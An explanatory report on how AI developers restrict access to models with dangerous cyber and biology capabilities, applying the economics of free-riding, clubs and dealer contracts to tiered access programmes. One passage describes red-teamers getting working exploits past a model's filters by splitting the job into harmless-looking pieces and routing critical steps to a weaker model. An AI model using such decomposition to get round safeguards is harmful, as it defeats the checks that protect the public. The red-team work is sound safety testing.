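# Restricted access to dangerous-capability AI models and free-riding among developers, deployers and customers

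## What restricted access is and who is involved

Restricted access means offering an AI model, or its riskier abilities, only to customers the developer has approved. Anthropic, an American AI company, has distributed its most capable models this way since April 2026. Those models can find and exploit software flaws at a level few human experts reach, and the skill is as useful for breaking into a computer network as for protecting one.

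Developers usually grant access in tiers. Each access tier sets which models and functions a customer may use and under what safeguards, meaning measures that block or limit harmful use. Safeguards cost money to build, checks on applicants take time, and refusals lose sales, but much of the resulting safety benefits people and companies that paid for none of it. Some developers, deployers and customers may therefore free-ride on others' precautions.

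### From developer to end user

A developer trains a model and controls who may use it. A deployer uses the developer's model in its own work, or builds it into a product for others. An end user reaches the model through a deployer. If a security company builds Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 into a tool that repairs software, and a hospital buys the tool, then Anthropic is the developer, the security company is the deployer and the hospital is the end user. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) reports that products of this kind were on their way in August. The hospital's staff would give the tool a defined task and get back, say, a list of suggested patches, without ever typing a request to Mythos themselves.

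The chain can also be shorter. For example, a bank that runs the model on its own code is a deployer that serves no end user.

Customers can get access through several channels. The simplest is direct service, in which the customer signs up with the developer and sends requests to the developer's interface. Another is a cloud platform, a company that rents out computing power and also offers other firms' models. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, announced on 1 September that all its customers could use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, while Claude Mythos 5.1 was available only with limited access, so the developer's access tiers also applied on the platform. A third channel is a reseller, which buys access and sells it under its own contract. The developer may then know the reseller's name but not who the customers are.

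One company can fill several of these roles. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a programme that gave chosen organisations the unreleased Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are launch partners that use the model themselves, and other participants can access it through their cloud platforms. Google also develops competing models.

### What makes a capability dangerous

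A dangerous capability is a model ability that could seriously help someone trying to cause large-scale harm. The leading example is finding vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an outsider make a program do something its makers never intended. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security and used to run firewalls and other critical equipment. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Anthropic reported it to the maintainers, and a patch followed.

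A criminal with the same model could have read the same code and got the same answer. Their work differs only afterwards, when the defender writes a patch and the criminal writes an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do damage. But professional testers also write exploits, with the owner's permission, to learn whether a defence holds, and attackers study published patches to work out what the flaw was. In its account of the safeguards on an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, Anthropic says the difference lies in who does the work and whether they have authority for it. A developer can rarely tell either from the text of a request, so it has good reason to want to know its customers.

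Anthropic's own tests suggest that the danger is growing more in exploiting software flaws than in finding them. According to the company's *System Card* (2026) for its September models, researchers gave several models entry points into 228 open-source projects and asked them to find a flaw and build an exploit from it. Mythos 5.1, the restricted model, got at least as far as a crash in 78.7% of trials, no better than its predecessor Mythos 5 (80.0%) or the less capable Claude Opus 5 (79.4%). But it hijacked the running program on 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5. In a second test, on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts and Opus 5 in 131. That test was easier than a real attack because the models started from known crashes and the setup left out the browser's sandbox, a layer that contains a break-in.

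Biology is the other main case. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. The model also scores well on protein design and organic chemistry, skills that legitimate laboratories want, so harmful and legitimate uses conflict much as they do in software.

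### The whole model, its functions or its weights

Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, divide an access decision into which parts of a model to share, in what manner, and with which groups. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, give the example of a developer that might give a government safety institute the model's inner files, let trusted researchers retrain it through a controlled interface, and offer the public a chat window. For dangerous capabilities, the practical options are to withhold the whole model, some of its functions, or its weights.

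In April 2026, Anthropic restricted a whole model, Mythos Preview, to its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and said that it did not plan a general release. Everyone else went without the model's ordinary skills, such as better programming, as well as its dangerous ones. Restricting functions is less wasteful, because the developer still sells the model widely but blocks particular kinds of work, and lifts some of the blocks for approved customers.

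The weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever has them can run the model. Some developers publish theirs, making the model open-weight, so anyone can download it and use it outside the developer's control. A developer that keeps the weights and runs the model on computers it controls can monitor how customers use it, slow or cut off their access, and update the safeguards. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that the developer loses all these powers over any downloaded copy. Refusals trained into the model then offer little protection. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing.

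A developer can therefore restrict access to a model only if it keeps control of the weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, treats protecting the weights from theft and limiting dangerous capabilities to vetted users as separate tasks. A company could limit access very well and still lose control over who uses the model if someone stole the weights.

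Structured access is a middle course between publishing a model and keeping it private. Shevlane named it in *Structured access* (2022), where he proposed that developers offer controlled, arm's-length use of their systems instead of releasing them openly. He argues that developers must restrict what users do with a system and also prevent them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it.

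### One model with two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026, are the clearest example of restricted functions. They have identical weights, but Fable 5.1 is on general sale with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to individuals and organisations verified through one of the company's programmes. The drawback is that anyone who stole Fable's weights would also have Mythos's.

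In cybersecurity, the extra safeguards work in two stages. A probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and flags exchanges that look related to cybersecurity. A second AI model then checks each flagged exchange, and the two results together determine whether it is blocked. On most interfaces, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers blocked requests instead. The filters triggered so consistently in Anthropic's cyber tests that the company treats Fable 5.1 as equal to Opus 4.8 on such tasks and reports no separate scores for it. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the June version, Fable 5, redirected some biology, chemistry and distillation requests in the same way. Distillation means training a second model on the first model's answers, which can copy part of a capability without access to the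 weights.

Fable's filters aim to stop requests for ransomware and other malware, but also for exploit writing and penetration testing, which security professionals do every day. They aim to allow secure coding, fixing known flaws and responding to an attack in progress. Fable 5.1 customers may search for new flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files made from it. Anthropic reasons that people who search source code are more often defenders, and that attackers often have only the binary to work from. The company concedes that some people study binaries for innocent reasons.

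Trajectory Labs, an outside firm under contract to Anthropic, tested the boundary by spending about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get exploits for publicly documented flaws. It never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions the testers produced a working one by splitting the job into harmless-looking pieces for Fable and using a weaker model for the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable's help. That may be right, but the company reports no test of it. A filter that screens requests has difficulty when a customer never reveals the purpose of the work.

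Some customers benefit from Mythos without being able to prompt it directly. Claude Security, which is open to all Anthropic Enterprise customers, uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Anthropic considers this much less risky than direct access because the user cannot steer the model towards an attack. A list of flaws is still useful to an attacker, so the arrangement also relies on customers scanning only their own code.

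### The cost of refusing everyone and of serving everyone

A developer could avoid choosing who gets access by selling the dangerous capability to nobody, but this would hurt defenders. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities within weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. If the company had locked the model away without using it, those flaws would have stayed open until somebody else found them. In April, Anthropic expected other developers' models to become similarly skilled before long, perhaps including some controlled by less careful people. If that forecast is right, refusing everyone gains the public little time and gives up the defender-first window, the period in which chosen defenders have a capability before it becomes widely available. The case for refusing everyone is much stronger if rivals are slow to catch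 up.

Even limited refusals disrupt legitimate work. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to catch some harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. Fable 5.1 blocks less defensive programming than Fable 5 did but more than Opus 5 does, and these blocks interrupt people trying to make software safer. Kembery and colleagues add that tight access can delay safety research and concentrate power over advanced AI in a few hands.

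Serving every customer shifts the harm from misuse onto the public. When an attacker uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer, though they had no part in the sale. Economists call this kind of harm a spillover. Cybercrime is expensive even without AI. Anthropic puts its worldwide cost at perhaps $500 billion a year, while admitting that the figure is hard to estimate. The company has a commercial interest in how powerful its models sound, but outsiders share the concern. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis of the April launch by the policy institute IAPS, cites independent evaluations as well as Anthropic's own and urges governments to treat such capabilities as a national security risk.

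Kembery and Reed observe that wider access can bring a company more paying customers even where it also makes malicious users more capable. The company collects the revenue while others bear most of the harm, so its accounts reflect the revenue more fully than the harm.

### Free-riding, moral hazard and adverse selection

Free-riding means benefiting from another party's effort while contributing less than one would if one bore the full consequences. For example, four flatmates share a dirty kitchen. An hour's cleaning is worth £5 to each of them, but the trouble of doing it is equivalent to losing £8. Each therefore prefers to wait for another to clean, although the household would gain £12 overall if someone did. With restricted access, the effort is safety work, and a developer, a deployer or a customer could wait for another party to do it.

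Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss. A driver with full insurance on a hire car may park in spaces he would avoid with his own. Similarly, a deployer may take less care over who uses its account if the victim of an attack would be a stranger.

Adverse selection means attracting the wrong applicants because the seller cannot tell them from the right ones. An all-you-can-eat restaurant attracts the heaviest eaters because it charges everyone the same price and cannot identify them in advance. Similarly, a programme that offers powerful hacking tools to defenders will also appeal to attackers, who have good reason to apply and pose as defenders.

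## Free-riding in tiered distribution

A developer that sells through deployers, like a manufacturer that sells through shops, depends on other firms to do costly work with the final customer. Economists have studied the manufacturer's problem for decades, and their answers help show when free-riding is likely under restricted AI access.

### The shop that pays for the demonstration

In *Why Should Manufacturers Want Fair Trade?*, Telser (1960) sought to explain why some manufacturers set minimum resale prices, which Americans then called "fair trade", even though shops that accept thinner margins sell more goods. He argued that certain goods sell best with a special service, such as a demonstration, and that a shopper can get the service in one shop and buy in another.

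Suppose every shop pays the manufacturer 100 for an amplifier, and demonstrations cost 10 per unit sold. Ignoring other costs, a shop that gives demonstrations and charges 110 breaks even. A discounter across the road gives no demonstrations, charges 102 and makes 2 on each sale. A shopper can listen to the amplifier in the first shop, then buy it from the discounter and save 8.

Suppose that 100 shoppers hear the demonstration and half of them then buy from the discounter. The full-service shop has spent 1,000 on demonstrations and sold 50 amplifiers, so demonstrations have cost it 20 per sale instead of 10, and it loses 500 overall. It could raise its price to 120, but that would be 18 more than the discounter charges, and more shoppers would leave. If it matched the discounter's 102, it would lose 8 on every sale even if everyone stayed. Its best choice is to stop giving demonstrations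 and charge 102 as well.

The discounter has now lost the service that brought it customers. If only 60 of the 100 shoppers will buy an amplifier they have never heard, the manufacturer loses 40 sales. At a profit of 30 each, it loses 1,200, more than the 1,000 spent on demonstrations. The demonstrations were worth their cost, but no shop could afford to provide them. Klein (2009), in *Competitive Resale Price Maintenance in the Absence of Free Riding*, stresses that this collapse is the real damage. Cheap amplifiers with free advice next door would suit shoppers very well if the arrangement could last.

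### What the argument needs

The effort has to be costly. If demonstrations were free, the full-service shop could match any discount and carry on.

Free-riding also requires that the benefit reach someone who did not pay for it. Klein contrasts demonstrations with free parking, a quick checkout and luxurious furnishings. These amenities cost money, but shops provide them without prompting because a shopper cannot enjoy them at one shop while buying from another. Even where a shopper could switch, the saving may not be worth the trip. Klein doubts that many people let an assistant help them choose a shirt and then look for a cheaper one elsewhere.

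Finally, free-riding requires that nobody has a practical way to charge for the effort or enforce it by contract. If the shop charged 10 to hear the amplifier, the discounter's advantage would disappear. The manufacturer could also require demonstrations in its contracts with shops and check that they happen. Goldberg includes this condition when he states the argument in *The Free Rider Problem, Imperfect Pricing, and the Economics of Retailing Services*, where the service disappears if the manufacturer cannot control the shops that free-ride.

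How often contracts fail is disputed. According to *Economics of distribution and franchising*, the competition lawyer Robert Pitofsky held that a contract can spell out what service a dealer must give, as franchise agreements do in great detail. The usual reply is that contracts are incomplete, because nobody can write down every situation in advance or prove in court that a salesman was unhelpful. Mahlstein (2009), in *Vertical Restraints and Competition Policy*, doubts this reply, arguing that customers can easily see what service a shop gives, so it is hard to understand why the supplier can't find out too.

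Free-riding requires all three conditions. Selling for less than a rival is ordinary competition, and benefiting from a neighbour's work is often harmless. These become free-riding only when someone does too little as a result.

### Choosing dealers and fixing prices

Manufacturers have three common remedies. The first is selective distribution, in which the manufacturer supplies only shops that meet its standards, so it can refuse to supply the discounter. The second is exclusive territories, in which each dealer gets its own area. A shopper who has heard the amplifier then has no rival dealer nearby, and the local dealer keeps the sales its demonstrations produce. The third is a minimum price. If it is set at 110, the discounter can stay open, but the shopper saves nothing by buying there.

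The minimum price stops price competition, but Klein shows that it does not make shops give demonstrations. A shop that skips the demonstration now has an extra 10 on each sale, which it can spend on free installation for its own customers to attract shoppers who heard the amplifier elsewhere. The manufacturer still has to tell the shops what it expects, check that they do it and drop those that don't.

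These remedies can also leave some buyers worse off. Mahlstein points out that people who already know which product they want gain little from more service but still pay the higher price. The manufacturer chooses the mix of price and service that wins over hesitant customers.

### Dealers with something to lose

*Vertical Restraints as Contract Enforcement Mechanisms* (Klein and Murphy, 1988) explains restrictions on dealers differently. In the theory, as Klein's later article sets it out, the manufacturer pays each dealer a little more than the service costs, through a protected margin or extra sales. It then monitors the dealers and stops dealing with any that skimp on the service. A dealer provides the service because it would otherwise lose a profitable relationship. Minimum prices and exclusive territories help keep other dealers from competing that profit away.

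The arrangement works if the present value of the future profit from behaving well is greater than the immediate gain from skimping. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, had already derived a similar condition for sellers who promise quality. The extra profit is necessary because manufacturers take time to catch offenders and miss some. A dealer that only breaks even loses nothing when the manufacturer drops it, so it has reason to keep the money meant for demonstrations until then.

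The extra margin needed to deter skimping need not be large. In Klein's example, a dealer could gain 10% of its sales for one year by skimping. If the interest rate is 5%, an extra margin of 0.5% of sales is enough to deter this, because 0.5% a year forever is worth 10% today. The margin must be much larger if the dealer could also use the year to cut prices and win a lot of new customers.

The contract matters less under this theory because the manufacturer does not have to prove anything to a judge. It only has to notice poor service reasonably often and be willing to end a relationship that the dealer wants to keep. The same reasoning would apply to a deployer that earns well from a restricted model and has no equally good substitute, but a deployer that could switch to a rival model within a week would have much less to lose.

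### Sweets, jeans and other objections

Many products with minimum prices need no demonstration. Pitofsky defended a strict ban on minimum prices in *Why Dr. Miles Was Right*, and Klein quotes his list of products that had been sold this way, including boxed sweets, pet food, vitamins, shampoo and men's underwear. Shoppers seem unlikely to get advice about underwear in one shop before buying it in another. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting in a 2007 case before the US Supreme Court, accepted Telser's argument in principle but asked how often free-riding is serious enough to deter dealers from investing.

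Some companies have claimed free-riding where there was none. When American regulators challenged minimum prices for Levi's jeans, the company's economists argued that shoppers found their size in the dressing rooms of full-service shops and then bought from discounters that had none. But the discounters that worried Levi Strauss did have dressing rooms. An AI developer might similarly describe an ordinary commercial restriction on access as protection against careless rivals.

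Klein accepts much of this and argues that manufacturers may still need to pay for service, because a dealer usually gains less from promoting a brand than its maker does. He writes the condition as

M<sub>R</sub> × (dQ<sub>R</sub>/dS) < M<sub>M</sub> × (dQ<sub>M</sub>/dS)

where M is the profit on an extra sale, Q is the quantity sold and S is the amount of promotion. The letter R stands for the retailer and M, as a subscript, for the manufacturer. Take Russell Stover, an American maker of boxed chocolates that wanted prominent displays in drugstores and card shops. Suppose a display sells ten more boxes, but six of the buyers would otherwise have bought another brand in the same shop. The shop has gained only four sales. If it makes 2 on each, it gains 8, while Russell Stover makes 3 on each of ten boxes and gains 30. A shop that has to spend 12 on the display won't bother, although nobody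 is free-riding on its display.

A deployer could likewise take too little care simply because the benefit of that care goes mostly to the developer or the public. This would be a problem, but it would not show that the deployer was relying on another company's precautions.

The manufacturer can also pay for the service directly. Klein's earlier *Economics of Franchise Contracts* (1995) describes how perfume makers hire and train their own staff to work in department stores, and how Ralph Lauren pays to build its own sections inside them. Mahlstein considers such direct investment less restrictive than limits on whom a dealer may sell to or at what price. A developer that can run the safeguards itself may not need to persuade deployers to do so. This option is less useful for work that only the deployer can do, such as identifying which of its employees made a suspicious request.

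*Advertising as Special Service Provision Under Non-Price Vertical Restraints*, an analysis of exclusive territories in beer distribution, recounts that Telser also offered another explanation, in which the restrictions serve a cartel of manufacturers and distributors that limits competition and keeps prices high. A minimum price or a closed list of dealers looks the same from outside whichever explanation is true. Telling them apart requires finding out whether the service exists, whether it would disappear without the restriction, and who profits.

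### Clubs that keep out people who do not pay

The free-riders discussed so far are dealers inside the distribution chain. Restricted access also separates those who have the model from those who do not, and the economics of clubs helps to explain the effects of that separation.

Buchanan (1965), in *An Economic Theory of Clubs*, studied goods that people can share up to a point, such as a swimming pool. Each new member lowers everyone's dues but makes the pool more crowded. Suppose the pool costs 900 a year and each member values it at 100 minus the number of members, N. A member's net benefit is then

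100 − N − 900/N

Each member gains 25 when there are 15 members and 40, the most possible, when there are 30. With 60, the dues are only 15 each, but crowding brings the gain back down to 25. The club is at its best size when the crowding caused by one more member just cancels the saving in dues. Essential Scholars' *Essential James Buchanan* (2023) adds that a club has to choose the size of the pool and the number of members together, since each affects the other.

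A club good is one that people can share while excluding others. A club can therefore prevent free-riding by excluding anyone who has not paid. Some goods cannot be restricted this way. Once somebody repairs a flaw in widely used free software, anyone can install the repair, and one company's use of it takes nothing from another's. Buchanan says that for such purely public goods, even a club including everyone would be too small, because one more member could always share the cost without crowding anybody.

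### Why small groups do better

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, asked when people will pay for something that benefits a whole group. His test compares a member's share of the benefit with the cost. If V is the value to the group, C is the cost and F is the fraction of the value that goes to one member, that member will pay for the whole thing if

F > C/V

In the flatmates' kitchen, an hour's cleaning costs £8 and is worth £20 to the household, so C/V is 0.4. Each of the four gets only 0.25 of the benefit, so nobody cleans. Now suppose one flatmate loves cooking and values a clean kitchen at £9 instead of £5. The total value rises to £24 and C/V falls to 0.33. Her share of the benefit is 0.375, which is now more than C/V, so she cleans and the others benefit for nothing. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, meaning that the member with the most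 at stake carries more than a fair part of the burden.

She will probably still clean less than the household would like. A member stops when another £1 of effort would bring that member less than £1 of benefit. Someone who receives a quarter of the group's benefit therefore stops while another £1 of effort would bring the group almost £4.

As a group grows, each member's share of the benefit usually shrinks and people stop noticing who has contributed. Olson distinguished groups in which one member gains enough to provide the whole benefit alone from somewhat larger ones in which nobody gains that much but a missing contribution is still noticeable. The result in these larger groups is uncertain, because a member may contribute for fear that the others will stop if he stops, or he may hold out. In a very large group, where one person's contribution makes no noticeable difference, Olson expected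 nobody to contribute without compulsion or a separate reward that only contributors receive. He added that a group can make its members' efforts easier to notice by publishing who has contributed.

### How a closed programme can help or hurt

A restricted programme can offer such a reward. Suppose 50 companies depend on the same free software. Finding and fixing its flaws would cost 120 in total and be worth 10 to each company, or 500 altogether. No company will pay 120 to gain 10, so the flaws remain. Now suppose a developer admits ten companies to a restricted model on condition that each contributes 12 towards the repairs. Access is worth another 20 to each member for work on its own private code. A member therefore receives 30 for its 12, a net gain of 18, while a company that stays outside gets the repairs free and gains 10. Each of the ten does better by joining, and together their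 contributions cover the full cost of the repairs.

The same boundary can also make free-riding worse. The 40 companies outside receive repairs worth 400 and contribute nothing. If they would never have paid, the developer loses nothing by excluding them. But if some were willing to pay, the closed programme has excluded companies that could have shared the cost, which would have been only 2.40 each if split among all 50. It is also unfair to call a company a free-rider when it asked to take part and the developer refused.

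Whether a group's members want others to join depends on their goal. Olson noted that firms welcome allies when they lobby for lower taxes, since one firm's tax cut takes nothing from the rest, but want fewer competitors when they sell in the same market. A bank with early access to a restricted model might have both motives. It gains when other banks repair shared software, but it may also benefit from having better defences than they do. It could therefore support wider sharing of repairs while quietly opposing wider access to the model.

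Clubs can also free-ride on each other. The lecture notes *Voluntary Public Goods Provision* (2017) describe two clubs that contribute to the same public good. Each has a reason to let someone poorer than its typical member decide how much to spend, because a poorer person will commit the club to less and the other club will make up part of the difference. If both clubs do this, their total contribution falls. Similarly, two developers with rival access programmes could each leave the other to repair software that both sets of customers use.

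### Where to look in AI access

The comparison with shops is limited. Telser's manufacturer wants shops to resume demonstrations because it loses sales without them, whereas much of the harm from lapses in safety work falls on third parties. A developer that stopped all free-riding among its customers might therefore still demand too little care from them. Under tiered access, free-riding could arise in three places.

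A developer and a deployer may each rely on the other's precautions. A deployer might skip checks on its users because the developer filters every request, or a developer might vet deployers loosely because it expects them to know their own customers. Filters and identity checks both cost money, and both companies benefit from avoiding a disaster, so the first two conditions are easily met. The third is less certain. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can see the requests and write duties into the contract, but one that sells through a reseller may not know who is using the model. Free-riding also requires that one company's precautions replace some of the other's. Identity checks are still needed alongside a good filter if the filter cannot distinguish a thief from a professional tester.

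A deployer that spends 10 per customer on checks may lose business to a careless one that charges 8 less. This is free-riding in Telser's sense only if the careless deployer benefits from the careful one's checks and the developer cannot enforce the same checks on everyone. Checks on one deployer's customers do not protect another's, but the careless deployer could still benefit through a shared reputation, for example if a clean record among most deployers persuades the developer to keep the programme open to all of them. If it gains nothing from its rival's checks, it is undercutting the rival and leaving others to bear the risk, which is moral hazard.

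The most likely spillover between members and outsiders is a repair. When Anthropic reported the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, every organisation that installed the patch became safer, whether or not it had access to Mythos Preview. Repairs take skilled people's time, and nobody can easily charge for a patch to free software, so all three conditions can hold. This does not yet show that members do less because outsiders benefit. Olson's rule suggests that some members will do the work anyway, because a company that runs the software on a million machines may gain more from a patch than the patch costs.

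## How developers decide who gets access

A developer that wants widely used software repaired can start by giving access to the organisations that maintain it, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it chose the members of Project Glasswing. Two months earlier, OpenAI had opened a programme in which security professionals could apply and prove their identity. By the end of the year, both companies ran application schemes with several tiers, and the US government had a say in some of the decisions.

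### Project Glasswing

Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners. Nine were technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and the security firm CrowdStrike. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. The 40 or so further organisations brought the programme's initial membership to about 50. Anthropic charged by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. The price was $25 per million tokens the model read and $125 per million it wrote, but Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits to cover the bills.

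In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications, which were largely missing from the first group. Many were vendors whose code governments and other organisations rely on. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

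Anthropic said that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The estimate is based on how many people the code reaches rather than the organisation's size, so a small nonprofit can qualify if its software is on half the world's phones. Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model.

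The benefit of giving an organization access depends on how much the model lowers its risk of attack as well as on how many people it serves. Suppose a payments company has 100 million customers and a strong security team, and the model would cut its yearly chance of a major attack by 0.1 percentage points. That would spare 100,000 people a year on average. For a group of water utilities that serves 4 million people and has old software and few specialists, the model might cut the chance by 5 percentage points and spare 200,000. A developer that ranked applicants by the number of people at risk would still pick the payments company. Anthropic has not said that it ranks applicants this strictly, and its June group included water suppliers.

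Picking partners one at a time also limits how many can get access. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced cyber capabilities. Even if the number were only 200,000, its 200 partners would be 0.1% of the total.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Security professionals could already apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to use its Opus and Sonnet models with relaxed safeguards. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic announced three tiers for the program and added the restricted Mythos models to all of them. Anthropic's document *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules in force in December.

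Defense Access is the broadest tier. It covers responding to attacks, analysing malware and confirming whether a suspected flaw is real. An individual can apply with a government photo ID and perhaps a live selfie, and an organisation with its business registration. Applicants also describe their security work. Anthropic aims to answer within two days, which leaves little time to do more than check documents.

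Red Team Access is for organisations that do penetration testing and other authorised attacks. Anthropic asks applicants to prove that they already do this work. An established testing firm can offer a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without either can qualify if it has been in business for a year, employs at least two certified testers and can provide a recent test report, work contract or client reference. A company's in-house team must show that the company runs a serious security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

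Specialized Access covers the most dangerous authorised work, such as trying to break into power grids, flight operating systems or the networks through which banks pay each other. The applicant has to show that it is allowed to test such systems and explain what it can't do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid isn't enough to qualify. Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government and gives no target date for an answer.

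Glasswing members move into Specialized Access without needing new approval for current models, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as it stood in October. A company that Anthropic chose in April because its code was important therefore gets the tier meant for the riskiest testing. A newcomer with equally important code would usually start with Defense Access, which Anthropic recommends for most operators of critical infrastructure.

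Approval covers an organisation's work on its own systems. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate permission for each service or product. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services, in which the firm's staff run the model, review its work and give the client only the finished result. It also accepts products built on Defense Access if the client can neither direct the model nor see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept products that let clients write their own requests. A firm that serves clients without permission breaks the programme's terms and can lose its place.

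Anthropic prohibits some uses in every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system until it stops working. It also requires members to let it retain data so that it can look for misuse. For Mythos models the default period is 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the page for the version current in November. Customers that were already exempt from retention may keep their exemption for internal work. For now, only organisations with an exemption can use the programme on Amazon Bedrock, a service for renting AI models, because Bedrock doesn't support the human review of automated warnings that Anthropic normally requires.

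### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* announced the company's trusted access programme in February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for cybersecurity. Individuals could verify their identity through an automated process, while a small number of organisations got models that refused fewer requests.

In April OpenAI added further tiers and said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) explains that the highest tiers gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, which could look for flaws in compiled programs without the source code. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted the programme's size with the roughly 40 organisations that were getting Mythos Preview. But OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber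 itself only to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers at first, so the gap was narrower than those figures suggest. OpenAI also gave the model to American and British government institutes to test its abilities and safeguards.

By May, OpenAI had three levels of access, which its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrated with a published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. When a user asked for an exploit, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a tool to check whether a site ran the faulty version. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access wrote the exploit and built a vulnerable server to test it on, but refused to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to target a live website and, in a local test, broke into the server and read details of its operating system. OpenAI chose these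 examples, so they show where it intended to set the limits but not how reliably the models kept to them.

OpenAI introduced two access tiers in August under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI recommends to most defenders, offers general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for cybersecurity, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber, for authorised research into flaws and exploits.

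Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed its next, stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, because it reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. On 1 September the company announced that it would release Astra broadly but let only a limited group of testers use the model's full power (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). This resembles Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos.

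In November OpenAI released a version of Astra trained for security research. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as able to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within limits the researcher sets. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, selected Daybreak Red customers got it first, and all approved customers in that tier were to follow within weeks.

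Decisions about access matter more for GPT-6 Cyber than for earlier models. OpenAI said in May that GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5 and not much more capable. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on the company's own test of exploiting known flaws, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, OpenAI also says that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse. If those results hold up outside OpenAI, a security team that doesn't get into Daybreak Red now goes without a more capable model, whereas in May it would mostly have gone without permission to do certain jobs.

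OpenAI has been stricter than Anthropic about organisations passing on their access, at least in its written rules. In June, OpenAI told organisations to reserve their Trusted Access workspace for internal security work and to keep customer-facing products and third parties off it.

### The tiers compared

OpenAI reviews each request and says its decision depends on factors such as identity, evidence of trust, risk, the intended use and "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Anthropic lists more specific documents. For much of this access, both require a phishing-resistant login method, such as a physical security key, that doesn't give a fake website a password to steal. In the table, an access key is a code that lets a customer's software log in to the model.

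| Tier | Who may apply | What the developer checks | What the tier allows | Security and data conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations with a paid account | Identity or business registration, and a description of the work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming suspected flaws | Multi-factor login and weekly replacement of access keys. From 15 December 2026, phishing-resistant login and no long-lived keys. Data retention by default |
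| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Accreditation, certificates or past work | Penetration testing, simulated attacks, exploit development | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, controls on outgoing network traffic, staff background checks. Data retention by default |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations only, up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems and need for the tier, in a joint review with the US government | Testing critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | As for Red Team Access, plus one centrally managed login and malware protection on devices. Data retention by default |
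| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Identity, evidence of trust, risk, intended use, value to wider security | Finding flaws, analysing malware, responding to attacks and checking patches, with general-purpose models | A physical security key for individuals, phishing-resistant login for organisations |
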